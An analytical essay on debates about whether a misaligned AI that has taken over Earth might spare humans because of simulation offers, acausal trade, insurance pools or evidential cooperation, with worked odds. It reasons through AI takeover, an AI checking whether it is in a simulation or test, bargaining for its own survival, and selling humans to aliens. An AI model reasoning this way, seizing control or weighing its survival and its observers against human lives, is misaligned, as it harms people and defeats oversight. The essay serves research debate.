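Matolcsi offers to reward the AI rather than threatening to switch it off, as Nelson did. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagines a civilisation that gives its AI the right goals and settles a large part of the universe. It spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the civilisation watches what the AI does next.

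To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it and its successors will never harm humans, who get to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes so much smarter or better informed that it might be able to work out whether its world is real.

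If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that has taken over the real Earth faces the same choice, because it can't tell the two situations apart. If it binds itself and later becomes convinced that it was never in a simulation, its new code still stops it from harming anyone.

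The proposal protects the people outside the simulations. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to have no experiences at all, or to be played by volunteers from outside. He would give the full ten planets only to an AI that left living people alone, and would deduct some for each death during the takeover. An AI that killed everyone but ran their uploads would get two planets.

### The odds at which the bet pays

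Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in one and loses it one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. The rest of the universe makes no difference to the choice, because a real AI gets that either way. An AI with linear values will spare humans if

10 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

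This calculation gives no weight to how well people's lives go. The AI keeps humans alive only to get the reward, and it would preserve the pyramids for the same reason if the simulators wanted that instead. If they offered ten planets for killing everyone, the AI would have just as good a reason to do that. In the comments on *Alignment by default*, a forum post that also argues from the simulation hypothesis, its author wrote that none of this has anything to do with niceness and that it is "just selfish logic".

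The same author stressed that if sparing humans takes very little, even a low probability of being in a simulation is enough. But at Ord's rate, a month's delay to spare humans would put about 25 billion stars out of the AI's reach, so an AI with linear values would accept ten planets in return only if it were almost certain that it was in a simulation. To bring the required probability back down to 1/11, the simulators would have to offer 250 billion stars, or about two and a half galaxies. Matolcsi accepts that ten is a made-up number. He says the simulators should find out how much the AI expects to lose from the delay and promise it significantly more. He thinks enough people care about their families' survival to raise one part in ten million of humanity's future resources for this.

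The AI also has to get its value of *q* from somewhere. Suppose a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours succeed with their AI and the rest lose control of it. Each successful one runs *n* simulations and pays a reward *r* in each, and sparing humans loses a real AI an amount *c*. There are then *p* × *n* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *p* real ones, so

*q* = *pn* ÷ (*pn* + 1 − *p*),

and the bet pays if

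*p* × *n* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The number of simulations and the reward in each matter only through their product, the total that a successful civilisation gives out. If that total is one part in ten million of its resources, as Matolcsi suggests, and if the real AI could reach about as much of the universe as the civilisation has, even a quite low chance of success would give the AI enough reason to spare humans.

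| Delay from sparing humans | Share of resources lost | Chance of human success needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month, no aliens nearby | 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 6,600 |
| One year, no aliens nearby | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 550 |
| One month, aliens 100 million light years away | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 41 |
| One year, aliens 100 million light years away | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 13 |

These figures assume that successful civilisations would reward an AI for sparing humans and that the AI believes they would. The last row shows that sparing humans can be a bad bet for an AI that loses a year with competitors nearby, unless people are willing to offer a larger reward than Matolcsi expects.

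### Whether a simulation could fool the AI

Soares had argued that people with today's technology could not trick a superintelligence into thinking it was in their simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators in his scenario control a large part of the universe, have superintelligences, and only need to fool an AI just clever enough to take over one planet. They could tamper with its sensors and even its thinking. The AI also couldn't rule out that the world outside has different physics and far more powerful computers. As a last resort, the simulators could let life evolve on physical planets surrounded by fake stars.

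Soares raised a different doubt in the comments. Simulators don't know exactly which civilisations built a misaligned AI, so they have to guess, and far more civilisations are plausible than ever existed. He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Describing a plausible arrangement of the particles today is easy, but finding one that would lead back to the corner if time ran in reverse is extremely hard. If the simulators' guesses are that imprecise, they are very unlikely to simulate any particular AI.

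Matolcsi replied with an example of two AIs with different goals and histories. Each knows that one of them is in a simulation and that the simulated one will get ten planets if it gives up one. Both should give up a planet, although neither is a copy of the other. So the approach can work even if the simulators guess wrong, as long as the AI can't tell that they did. Soares resisted this at first, but conceded when the two tried to write down the terms of a bet on it. He still thought it might be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence about whether it was in a simulation.

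### Who the simulators would be

Even an AI that was sure it was in a simulation would need to know what the simulators wanted. Matolcsi thinks the most likely simulators of a planet about to develop advanced AI are civilisations that came from such a planet. Those might be humans or AIs that replaced them, but he thinks a human civilisation has at least as much reason to run the simulation. He published his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and learn that some people intend to reward AIs that spare humans.

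Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Other commenters suggested other possible simulators. Perhaps the Triassic relatives of crocodiles had a better chance than humans of eventually building a well-behaved AI. In that case, their descendants might do much of the simulating, and they could want something else entirely. Matolcsi replied that no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing to the primates and wished for a deal to protect its family. Some of the future humans running the simulations, however, might remember being afraid of AI.

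This helps if the AI is guessing who would care about Earth, but it helps less against a simulator who wants to control the AI for some other purpose. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* treats the mechanism as a security hole. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs that our AI can't distinguish from itself, and so control what environment our AI is most likely to be in. Humans who try to influence the AI this way have no special advantage, except that they may be the only ones who want the Earth left alone.

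Future humans might also decline to carry out the scheme. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, because he expected to care less once his friends were safe and a million years had passed. In the comments under his post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised against a firm commitment and said people should promise only to think it over carefully. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories often discussed on the forum, doubted that a commitment was even possible. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Wei Dai replied that a rich adult barely notices such a sum because money has diminishing returns for people, whereas future utilitarians may value every extra galaxy as much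 as the last. Matolcsi eventually promised only to argue for the scheme and contribute resources to it if no serious new objection had come up by then.

The simulators might find no acceptable way to reward some AIs. Matolcsi thinks an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about humans or other sentient beings, and giving it ten planets might be an atrocity. He would try to find a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting could have thirty planets instead of ten if it hunted robot foxes that felt nothing. An AI that could foresee that no such compromise existed would have no reason to spare anyone. Similarly, an AI that found its own existence miserable could infer that decent simulators would never have created it, so its world must be real.

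### Whether the AI would take the bet

A person can be shrewd in politics and still laugh at the idea of giving something up for a reward from simulators nobody has seen. Matolcsi thinks an AI with that attitude would probably be too unimaginative to take over the world, but he admits that such people are evidence against his view. One commenter suspected that the argument relies on people's confusion about anthropic reasoning and on the hope that an AI will be confused in the same way.

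Another worry is that anyone could manipulate an AI that accepts this sort of argument by promising it a big enough reward. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, even if the chance that God exists is small. An AI could protect itself by ignoring all offers of huge rewards at tiny odds. Turchin replies that the odds here aren't tiny, since the chance of being in a simulation may be well over a half. To the objection that an AI can imagine just as many far-fetched reasons to kill people as to spare them, he answers that an AI that spares humans can change its mind later, whereas killing everyone is irreversible.

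That second reply supports waiting, but Matolcsi wants the AI to commit irrevocably while it still knows relatively little. This is odd advice, since a capable agent would normally check whether an offer is genuine before accepting it. The rule against testing is meant to give the AI a reason not to check. If it investigates first, it keeps one planet in the real world but forfeits ten in the simulation, so under the original terms it should refrain whenever *q* is above 1/11. This works only if the AI believes that the simulators have such a rule and could detect a violation. The AI would also need to know how to change its goals permanently and reliably, which is itself an alignment problem. Matolcsi says it may take as long as it needs to solve this, since it would have to do so anyway before building smarter successors.

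A commenter pointed out that the AI could keep humans alive until it was advanced enough to work out what the likely simulators want, and then kill the humans if the deal looked bad. This would not satisfy Matolcsi's simulators. But most of the loss from sparing humans comes from the delay at the start, so an AI that had waited that long would gain little by killing them.

### Counter-simulations

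Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment on Matolcsi's post that a misaligned AI that wins could run simulations too. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many young AIs that take over and suffer no consequences for killing everyone. These simulations could be short and crude. If misaligned AIs win far more often than humans do, they also have far more resources for running simulations.

Suppose humans succeed in one case in 1,000 and run a million simulations after each success. That gives about 1,000 human-run simulations for every real takeover. If each victorious AI runs 99,000 simulations of its own, a young AI that can't tell which kind of world it is in has about a 1% chance of being in a human-run simulation.

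For an AI with linear values, though, this doesn't change the decision, because simulations in which nothing depends on how the AI treats humans reduce the expected gain and the expected loss from sparing them by the same factor. The chance that its world is real has also fallen by a factor of about 100, to 1 in 100,000. Its expected gain from sparing humans is a tenth of a planet and its expected loss is a hundred-thousandth of a planet, so the gain is still 10,000 times the loss.

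To change the outcome, the victorious AI would have to reward young AIs for killing humans, and Matolcsi replied that these rewards are what would really take a lot of resources. Some people would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth, while an AI with linear values would not give up more than a planet to gain one. He is less confident about an AI that mainly wants to survive. It could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and grant every copy eternal life, a strategy he says he doesn't know how to reason about.

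Bushnaq also doubted that simulations could improve on ordinary bargaining. If humans have a small chance of winning, they can expect to bargain for only a small share of what is at stake, which might keep them alive for a year rather than a billion years. Greenblatt suggested that even one part in 100 million of expected resources would be enough.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares argued that running simulations, however many, adds nothing to the proposal. Suppose humanity survives in only a billionth of reality but runs a trillion simulations there. An AI that counts copies of itself will think the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. But if it cares about how much of reality as a whole gets turned into paperclips, the simulators can offer it at most the billionth they control, and it would do better by seizing a whole universe in the cases where its world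 is real. Soares first offered this as a refutation. He withdrew that part when Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet, but he did not withdraw the claim that the number of simulations is irrelevant.

Habryka called the simulations "mostly a distraction" from a simpler trade in which successful humans predict what the AI will do and reward it accordingly. He is right about an AI that simply maximises expected value, as the inequality above implies. Matolcsi agrees that for such an AI, a million simulations that give it ten planets each are no better than one that gives it ten million.

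Matolcsi keeps the simulations in the proposal to influence AIs that are less inclined to acausal reasoning. An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its actions, so it would ignore a distant civilisation that had merely predicted its choice. But if it thinks it may be inside a simulation, it has a causal reason to spare humans, because the simulators would reward it for doing so. For this to work, the AI has to think that someone is really running the simulation. An AI might also reason more crudely, asking only which kind of world it is probably in, and then a million small rewards would work better than one enormous one. Running the simulations would probably take few resources compared with the rewards, so Matolcsi sees no reason to leave them out.

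Matolcsi's critics think he is counting on the AI to be foolish in a convenient way. Soares said that people are about as able to make an AI foolish in the right way as they are to align it. Greenblatt warned that an AI so responsive to simulations might lose everything it owned to other simulators making bigger demands. Matolcsi answers that human-like simulators may be the first that a young AI thinks of. If it has already committed itself to leaving humans alone, any bad deals it makes later may not matter to them. This is a reasonable hope for a narrow range of AIs, those clever enough to take over and to reason about simulators but not yet sophisticated enough to have settled how to respond to them.

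### Whether the offer is a threat

A threat here is a plan to make someone worse off than if you had left them alone, in order to change what they do. Many decision theorists think a sensible agent should ignore threats, because nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known never to give in. Nelson's plan to switch off disobedient copies looks much like a threat. Soares thinks Matolcsi's plan is one too, at least for an AI that cares about its own experiences and weights them by how many copies are having them. Nearly all of that AI's copies would have ruled a universe if nobody had run the simulations, but now most of them are in a simulation that someone else can stop.

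Matolcsi insists that he is making an offer. He wouldn't torture any AI, and even one that refused would usually get a server to run on. He argues that most goals are better served if the simulated AI exists. For example, a paperclip maximiser loses nothing when someone creates a second paperclip maximiser and offers it ten planets.

The charge that the simulations are a threat is harder to answer for AIs with limited goals, such as surviving, protecting a reward signal or finishing one large task. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask more of these AIs, because an extra planet is worth almost nothing to them. He would guarantee survival to a simulated AI that handed power to a successor with human values. An AI that only left humans alone would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25% chance. He keeps that last figure above zero partly so that the AI still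 benefits from having existed. It does benefit if it adds up its chances across all its copies. If it averages them, the simulations reduce its chance of survival from near certainty to 25% unless it complies, which is what Soares means by a threat. Matolcsi later agreed that this more ambitious plan would probably fail, because other simulators could make demands of the same AI.

### AIs that want reward

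Present methods may realistically produce an AI with limited goals, since developers train models by rewarding them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research considered the question for such systems in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). A reward-seeker wants a high training score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) places reward-seekers in a wider family of AIs that want either influence through being deployed or something that comes shortly before it in the chain of causes.

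An AI like this that has taken over can probably give itself all the reward it wants whether or not humans are alive, so it gives up almost nothing by sparing them. That makes *c* close to zero, and even a tiny chance that a simulator will reward mercy could be enough to justify sparing humans. But this works only if the AI regards a reward from outside its world as the kind it wants. An AI that cares only about the score recorded at the end of its current task would not value ten planets, though a simulator could offer to raise that score instead.

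An AI that is so easy to satisfy is also easy for others to influence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could win over many fitness-seekers because it often takes so little to satisfy them. It adds that remote incentives might influence them even if nobody had infiltrated the company that built them. Such an AI would lose very little by either sparing or killing humans, so its choice could depend on whether its simulators seem slightly more likely to reward mercy or something else.

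## Sparing humans through acausal trade or correlated choices

Habryka thought a trade between quantum branches, which needs no copy of the Earth, was simpler than Matolcsi's simulations. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that can no longer affect one another. Humans may build an AI with the right goals in some branches and lose control of one in others. The people who succeed could do something in their own branch that a misaligned AI in another branch wants, if that AI leaves the humans in its branch alive.

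### How two branches could trade

Suppose the misaligned AI wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. It leaves the Earth to the humans it has defeated, and in exchange the successful humans in another branch turn ten planets into paperclips. Both sides gain only if they care about what happens in a branch they will never see, the AI about the paperclips there and the humans about the people. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, because ten planets could hold far more happy people than one. He would accept it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

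Each side has to predict the other. The successful humans would have a superintelligence and plenty of time, so they could study how misaligned AIs arise, work out what those AIs want, and give planets only to the kinds that would spare people. The AI has to judge whether humans who succeeded would really do so. It has no reason to spare anyone if they would give it planets whatever it did, and they have no reason to give it any if it would spare people anyway.

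Timing makes such a trade harder. A commenter under Matolcsi's post noted that the AI would have to make its largest sacrifices during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. If its early choices don't depend on what the humans there would do, those humans have no reason to reward them. The commenter thought a clear commitment made in advance might solve this, because the AI could then read about the offer instead of having to deduce it. But it is doubtful that anyone alive today can bind their distant successors, as Wei Dai argued about the simulations.

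### Why the AI's decision theory matters

An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore this offer, as it would any offer from people it can't affect. Other decision theories are usually illustrated with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On the standard reading, causal decision theory recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because your cooperation is strong evidence that your copy cooperates too. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, also recommends cooperating, because it treats the two choices as results of a single computation.

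Soares, the best-known critic of this hope, does not reject acausal reasoning. In his 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, to which Matolcsi was replying, he argues that people mistake a theory about getting what you want for a friendly disposition. An AI that wants paperclips and follows such a theory cooperates with its copy because that produces more paperclips. It has no goodwill towards others just because they reason in the same way, and if humans build it carelessly and have nothing to offer, it will use them for paperclips. Humans also can't offer to release it only if it will treat them well later, because they can't read its mind well enough to make their choice depend on what it will do. Soares thinks people who could read an AI that well could probably build one with the right goals instead.

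A misaligned AI might not use an acausal decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that nothing clearly selects for one. A causal reasoner can commit in advance to any policy it expects to be profitable, which weakens the common argument that agents who use acausal theories end up richer. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding it, even seem to favour causal behaviour in the relevant problems. A causal reasoner can also cooperate with another program if each can read the other's code, but this doesn't help when the other program is in a branch that no signal can reach.

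Even two agents with the same decision theory might make unconnected choices, because they could model the problem differently, consider different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. This difficulty is serious when one party is a young AI on Earth and the other is a civilisation that has had a billion years to think, though it doesn't arise between exact copies.

### How much the payers must offer

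For an AI with linear values, the sums are simple once it accepts the reasoning. Branches differ in weight, which plays the part of a probability. Let *w* be the total weight of the branches that pay, relative to the branches where the AI has won. Let *s* be the share of their resources that the payers spend on what the AI wants, and *p* the price of sparing humans, as a share of the AI's own resources. If both sides control about the same amount in each branch, the AI comes out ahead when

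*w* × *s* > *p*.

Soares accepts this condition and writes the total offer as 1/(*X* × *Y*), where humanity survives in one part in *X* of reality and gives up one part in *Y* of its resources there. Greenblatt cautiously guessed that evolved life of all kinds controls about 1% of reality and would give a millionth of its resources to save others like itself, which makes the total offer one part in 100 million. A month's delay loses the AI about one part in 66 billion, so the offer would cover that loss about 660 times over.

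| Weight of payers | Share they pay | Total offer | Compared with a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 660 times the price |
| 1 in a billion | Everything | 1 in a billion | 66 times the price |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million billion | About 1/150,000 of the price |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | Everything | 1 in 4 × 10²² | Less than two trillionths of the price |

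The second and third rows use a survival rate that Soares granted for the sake of argument and called generous. At that rate, humans would have to give up more than 1.5% of everything they had to make the trade.

### Whether the surviving branches are too thin

Soares's main objection is that *w* is probably tiny. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance is mostly unsure how hard the problem is. We fail in almost every branch that starts from today if the problem is far too hard for our civilisation, and succeed in almost every one if it is easy enough. An AI that has just won has evidence that the problem was far too hard, in which case almost no nearby branch has surviving humans who could reward it for sparing us.

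The figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ comes from asking how many lucky accidents would have saved us. Each quantum event with even odds that has to go the right way halves the weight of the surviving branches. After 75 such events, the survivors could barely obtain one star for the people who lost, even if they traded away all their matter. Soares gave the figure as the limit for such a trade, not as an estimate of the branches' actual weight. He suspected that branches containing what we would call the same people have even less weight.

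The limit is much lower for keeping people physically alive. A month's delay puts about 25 billion stars out of the AI's reach, so survivors who offered everything they had could compensate the AI only if they were fewer than about 36 coin flips away. If they offered one part in ten million, as Matolcsi hopes, the limit would be about 12 coin flips.

There are more survivors among branches that split off earlier, because a few changed accidents 50 years ago would have led to different people being born. Soares thinks it very likely that 75 quantum events then would have been enough. But the people in those branches have less reason to think of us as themselves, and they have many more lost worlds to care about.

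Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered with an argument from Soares's own career. Suppose he is 35, and that humanity's chance of losing control would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. His birth depended on a quantum accident or so 35 years ago, so a change that small can shift the odds by at least one in ten billion. For a split ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined a few accidents that spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. Over a 20-year career, that week shifts the odds by roughly one in ten trillion, which is still vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi said that if Soares really thought nothing could shift the odds by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, he should give up AI safety and buy malaria nets.

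Soares replied that it can make sense to work on a problem whose outcome is already fixed if you don't know what the outcome is. He agreed that his work matters mainly in worlds where survival depends on his choices. For worlds that are already doomed, his best guess was still that more than 75 accidents would be needed, counting from today, but he said he hadn't thought about it much and could be persuaded otherwise.

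The career argument suggests that 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too pessimistic as an average. It is weaker evidence about the doomed worlds in particular, and Greenblatt admitted that he had averaged over worlds where Soares's work helps and worlds where it doesn't. He also agreed that a surviving share of one in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". The survivors would then have to give up about 15% of everything they owned to make up for one month's delay.

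Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, tried to avoid the whole problem by arguing that an infinite universe contains infinitely many successful humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides have equal bargaining power. A commenter replied that dividing one infinity by another gives no definite answer. Any usable theory has to assign each side a weight, and those weights can be very unequal.

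### Many lost worlds and many bidders

Even rich survivors would have to decide whom to rescue. Soares imagined that one branch in a billion is highly competent and survives. Each survivor could toss 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion lost civilisations and spend a small part of its wealth on it. This works if the survivors know which civilisations were lost. If they can only list plausible ones, and that list is 2⁵⁰ times longer than the true one, they would have to divide their resources by a factor of about 2⁸⁰ (2³⁰ for the billion lost civilisations, times 2⁵⁰), which leaves too little to secure a star for any of them.

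The AIs would also have different goals. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors don't know which AI killed the people they hope to save. A commenter calculated that if describing a misaligned AI's goals takes 100 bits, humans would need to compensate 2¹⁰⁰ different AIs, which would take far more resources than they have.

Matolcsi replied that the humans in any one successful branch don't have to compensate all the AIs. They can pick one at random, with probability proportional to how often AIs of its kind arise. An AI with any particular set of goals then wins in about one in 2¹⁰⁰ lost branches and is compensated in about one in 2¹⁰⁰ successful ones, so the two fractions cancel. Nobody has to identify that AI individually, as long as AIs with its goals are as common among those the humans compensate as among those that win.

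Humans would have to compete with other bidders. Soares pointed out that an AI in some other doomed branch might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples, and its branch might have more probability weight than ours. Matolcsi thinks few of these bidders would want the Earth in particular, whereas some humans would give a whole galaxy for it. That seems right if the AI has to give up only one planet. But if sparing humans means a delay that loses it 25 billion stars, the AI could instead use those stars' resources to make whatever another bidder wanted, so humans would have more competitors.

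### An insurance pool with aliens

Greenblatt proposed that a broader group could compensate AIs for sparing their makers. For example, the inhabitants of three planets might each see a 50% chance of losing control of their AI, with independent outcomes. They could all agree that any planet that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on persuading the other planets' AIs to spare their makers. If the AIs accept, people die only when all three planets lose control, and their chance of dying falls from 50% to 12.5%.

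A planet that has already succeeded no longer needs insurance, so it would help planets that failed only if it acts on the deal it would have wanted before it knew the result, as some acausal decision theories recommend. Soares accepts this kind of reasoning in general and expects some competent civilisations to use resources to help branches where their own history went wrong. He doubts that they would include humanity. To them, humanity would look like a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, whom other people would not accept into their cancer insurance pool.

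Greenblatt answered that people could join the pool at age ten, before anyone has started smoking. Soares didn't think competent civilisations would agree to ignore how competent they were. He said that an offer that becomes void if you think about it too hard looks like a swindle, and that they would have better things to insure against. For example, they could make a deal with the particular AI that their own rogue citizens might have launched.

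Greenblatt then restricted the pool to civilisations that seem no more competent than ours. If each faces an 85% chance of takeover, which is about what he took Soares to believe, it would be surprising if more than 99.9% of them failed. If only one in a thousand survived, each survivor would need to spend about one part in 66 million of its resources to cover a month's delay for all the rest. Soares thought there was a decent chance that the failures would be almost perfectly correlated. Much of his pessimism comes from the possibility that the problem is beyond any civilisation like ours, in which case none in the pool would survive to help the others.

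By the end, Greenblatt and Soares disagreed less. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely to secure human survival than anything like trade or insurance. He still gave insurance about a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's, provided that trades made out of kindness had not already achieved everything insurance could.

### What Soares conceded

While drafting the terms of their $100 bet, Soares conceded a point to Matolcsi about imprecise simulations, which he described in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The same concession applies to acausal trade with distant parties.

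He conceded that those offering the trade might not need to guess, because they could watch their own part of the universe until some species was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their example. As with the simulations, bad guesses need not ruin the trade if the AI can't tell them from the real thing, because AIs as a whole end up controlling more by accepting. This removes the extra factor of 2⁵⁰ from his argument about lost worlds.

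Soares also conceded that the share of aliens who would give up resources because of a bargain is "not vanishingly small", though he had earlier written as though almost none ever would.

He still held that failure is correlated across branches of humanity, so our surviving relatives would have little to pay with. His main conclusion was still that the proposal amounts to an AI selling humans to aliens. The aliens could introduce themselves, buy the AI's makers for one star and give them a second, rather than secretly testing the AI and paying it two stars for giving one to its makers. He argued that humans should therefore expect a strange future rather than a nice one, because it depends on what the buyers want them for.

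Matolcsi still disagreed with him on one point. If people only traded openly for the lives of doomed aliens, an AI that eventually learned there were no friendly aliens within reach would have no reason to keep its humans alive. Running some hidden simulations would protect people in that case too.

### Cooperation without a payer

An AI might also spare humans without expecting any particular agent to reward it. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) assumes that a very large universe contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If one agent takes the others' values into account, that is evidence that they take its values into account too. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the proposal, building on Douglas Hofstadter's concept of superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should cooperate because they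 will reach the same decision.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) distinguishes this kind of cooperation (ECL) from acausal trade, in which agents simulate one another to reach an agreement. In ECL, an agent chooses and treats its choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that one agent may help another that could never help it in return, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the first. Agents don't need to check whether others cooperated, just as you don't need to check what your exact copy did.

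Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. You can either take $1 for your own values or produce $3 that is split evenly across everyone's values. Your choice raises by 0.002 the chance that an agent with your values chooses the same, and by 0.001 the chance that an agent with other values does.

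If you take the dollar, that dollar goes toward your values, as does about $20 from like-minded agents who do the same, for a total of about $21. If you cooperate, most of the benefit comes from the other 990,000 agents. Each is 0.001 likelier to produce $3, of which 1% goes toward your values, for a total of $29.70. Your own contribution and those of like-minded agents bring this to about $30, so cooperating is better.

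The result depends on how strongly your choice is linked to the choices of agents with different values. In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile if that link falls below about 0.0007, roughly a third as strong as the link to agents who share your values. Nguyen and Aldred say people disagree sharply about the true ratio between these links. Nguyen thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile, but the two take no joint position.

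Treutlein's model gives a more general condition. A compromise benefits an agent if

(belief in other types × gain from their compromising) > (belief in its own type × loss from its own type's compromising).

An agent that is certain everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with. In a symmetric case with two types, let *q* be the chance each gives to a distant agent being of the other type, and suppose that returns grow with the square root of the resources spent. The best compromise then raises the expected value for each type by

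√((1 − *q*)² + *q*²) ÷ (1 − *q*) − 1.

The gain is about 41% when *q* is a half, 5% when it is a quarter and 0.6% when it is a tenth. It shrinks so fast because a less likely partner both gives less and receives less, which Treutlein calls a "double decrease". The gain shrinks more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

An AI with linear values does not have diminishing returns, so it gains from trade only if others can make what it wants more efficiently than it can, or if they have diminishing returns. It also has to decide what the compromise should be. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that superrational cooperation breaks down when the agents are not identical, because they can disagree about who should get most of the gains. They would then need to negotiate, but they cannot communicate. Treutlein suggests that they might all settle on a standard solution from bargaining theory,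 but shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise.

ECL gives an AI no special reason to spare the humans it has defeated. In Nguyen and Aldred's account, agents benefit others who also practise ECL, and people under an AI's control have no resources with which to benefit anyone. The AI would spare them only if agents elsewhere cared about their survival and the compromise gave that concern enough weight. Evolved civilisations might care, but the agents whose choices are most closely correlated with the AI's are probably other AIs that have taken over, and most of those may want things unrelated to humans, such as staples. ECL among those AIs could produce a universe that partly satisfies each of their goals but contains no people.

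Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* lists making misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as something people could try. Very few people work on the idea, though, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL states that it is not currently a research priority there. A commenter in the 2024 thread gave about a 15% chance that humans survive through something like ECL, and a 30% chance that they survive through insurance trades if nothing requiring fewer resources had saved them first.

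### Why anyone would pay

Both the trade and the insurance pool require someone to value keeping humans alive over other uses of their resources. Soares doubted that surviving humans would. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can have more fun together than apart, so survivors would rather keep their resources. Matolcsi replied that plenty of people already want to save the Earth in worlds where we lose, and that they could use their own share of resources to do it without persuading the utilitarians.

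The distant rescuers would also have to mind that particular people die where they are, even if identical people live happily somewhere else. If copies satisfied them, they would have little reason to trade for the originals. Soares suggested that they might simulate the lost people instead, since this avoids dealing with the AI at all. Another commenter wasn't sure why anyone would save humanity elsewhere when they could recreate the Earth at home, like a nature reserve. Matolcsi grants that the intuition that copies aren't enough may be incoherent, but he thinks many people have it strongly enough to give up a few planets.

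Soares distinguishes buyers who are keeping a bargain from buyers who act on goodwill or whim. A buyer bound by a reciprocal bargain would work out what the dead civilisation would have become, and help only if that civilisation would have done the same in the buyer's place. People who say they would rescue aliens killed by an AI and teach them the meaning of friendship don't usually add the condition that the aliens would have done the same for us. A buyer who doesn't care about that condition is being kind, and Soares expects such buyers to be more common than those keeping a bargain.

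The trade can therefore save people from an AI that has no kindness, but it often relies on kindness from someone else. The insurance pool is the main exception, because its members could contribute purely to protect themselves. Even then, the humans who died would have to count as members in good standing, and Soares and Greenblatt never agreed on whether they would.

Matolcsi thinks our own decisions may help save us. If we would give up resources to save others when we succeed at aligning AI, that is evidence that others in our position would do the same for us when we fail. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and thinks, "I would do that too, if I were big and strong." The child may reason a little like the firefighter but deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for a distant and far more competent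 civilisation, but rejects it for branches that contain genetic copies of people now alive, whose decisions should be quite closely correlated with ours. Soares thinks those branches are too small a share of all branches to save us.

How the spared humans are treated also depends on the trading partner's goodwill. An AI that spares humans to satisfy a distant partner will treat them however it expects that partner to reward. Matolcsi wants them left free on Earth. Soares warns that a partner might instead grant everyone freedom and a budget of wishes, in a way that many people would not survive. An alien partner with no interest in human welfare might want them for a ritual.

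### Selling humans to aliens the AI meets

An AI could also sell humans to aliens it meets as it expands. This is ordinary trade, so an AI that follows causal decision theory could plan for it as easily as any other AI. It only needs to think that it may meet buyers and that they might value humans enough to justify keeping us. Soares expects these sales to affect what happens to us much more than any insurance pool.

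If Matolcsi is right that expanding civilisations are at least 100 million light years away, the AI could not meet its first buyers for about 50 million years, even if both sides expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light. Over that time, storing brain scans would be much easier than looking after a living population. The AI could scan everyone, use the Earth as it liked and avoid nearly all of the delay that counts against sparing people. Ordinary trade therefore gives the AI a reason to preserve records of humans but not to leave them alive, unless buyers would offer much more for people who had never died.

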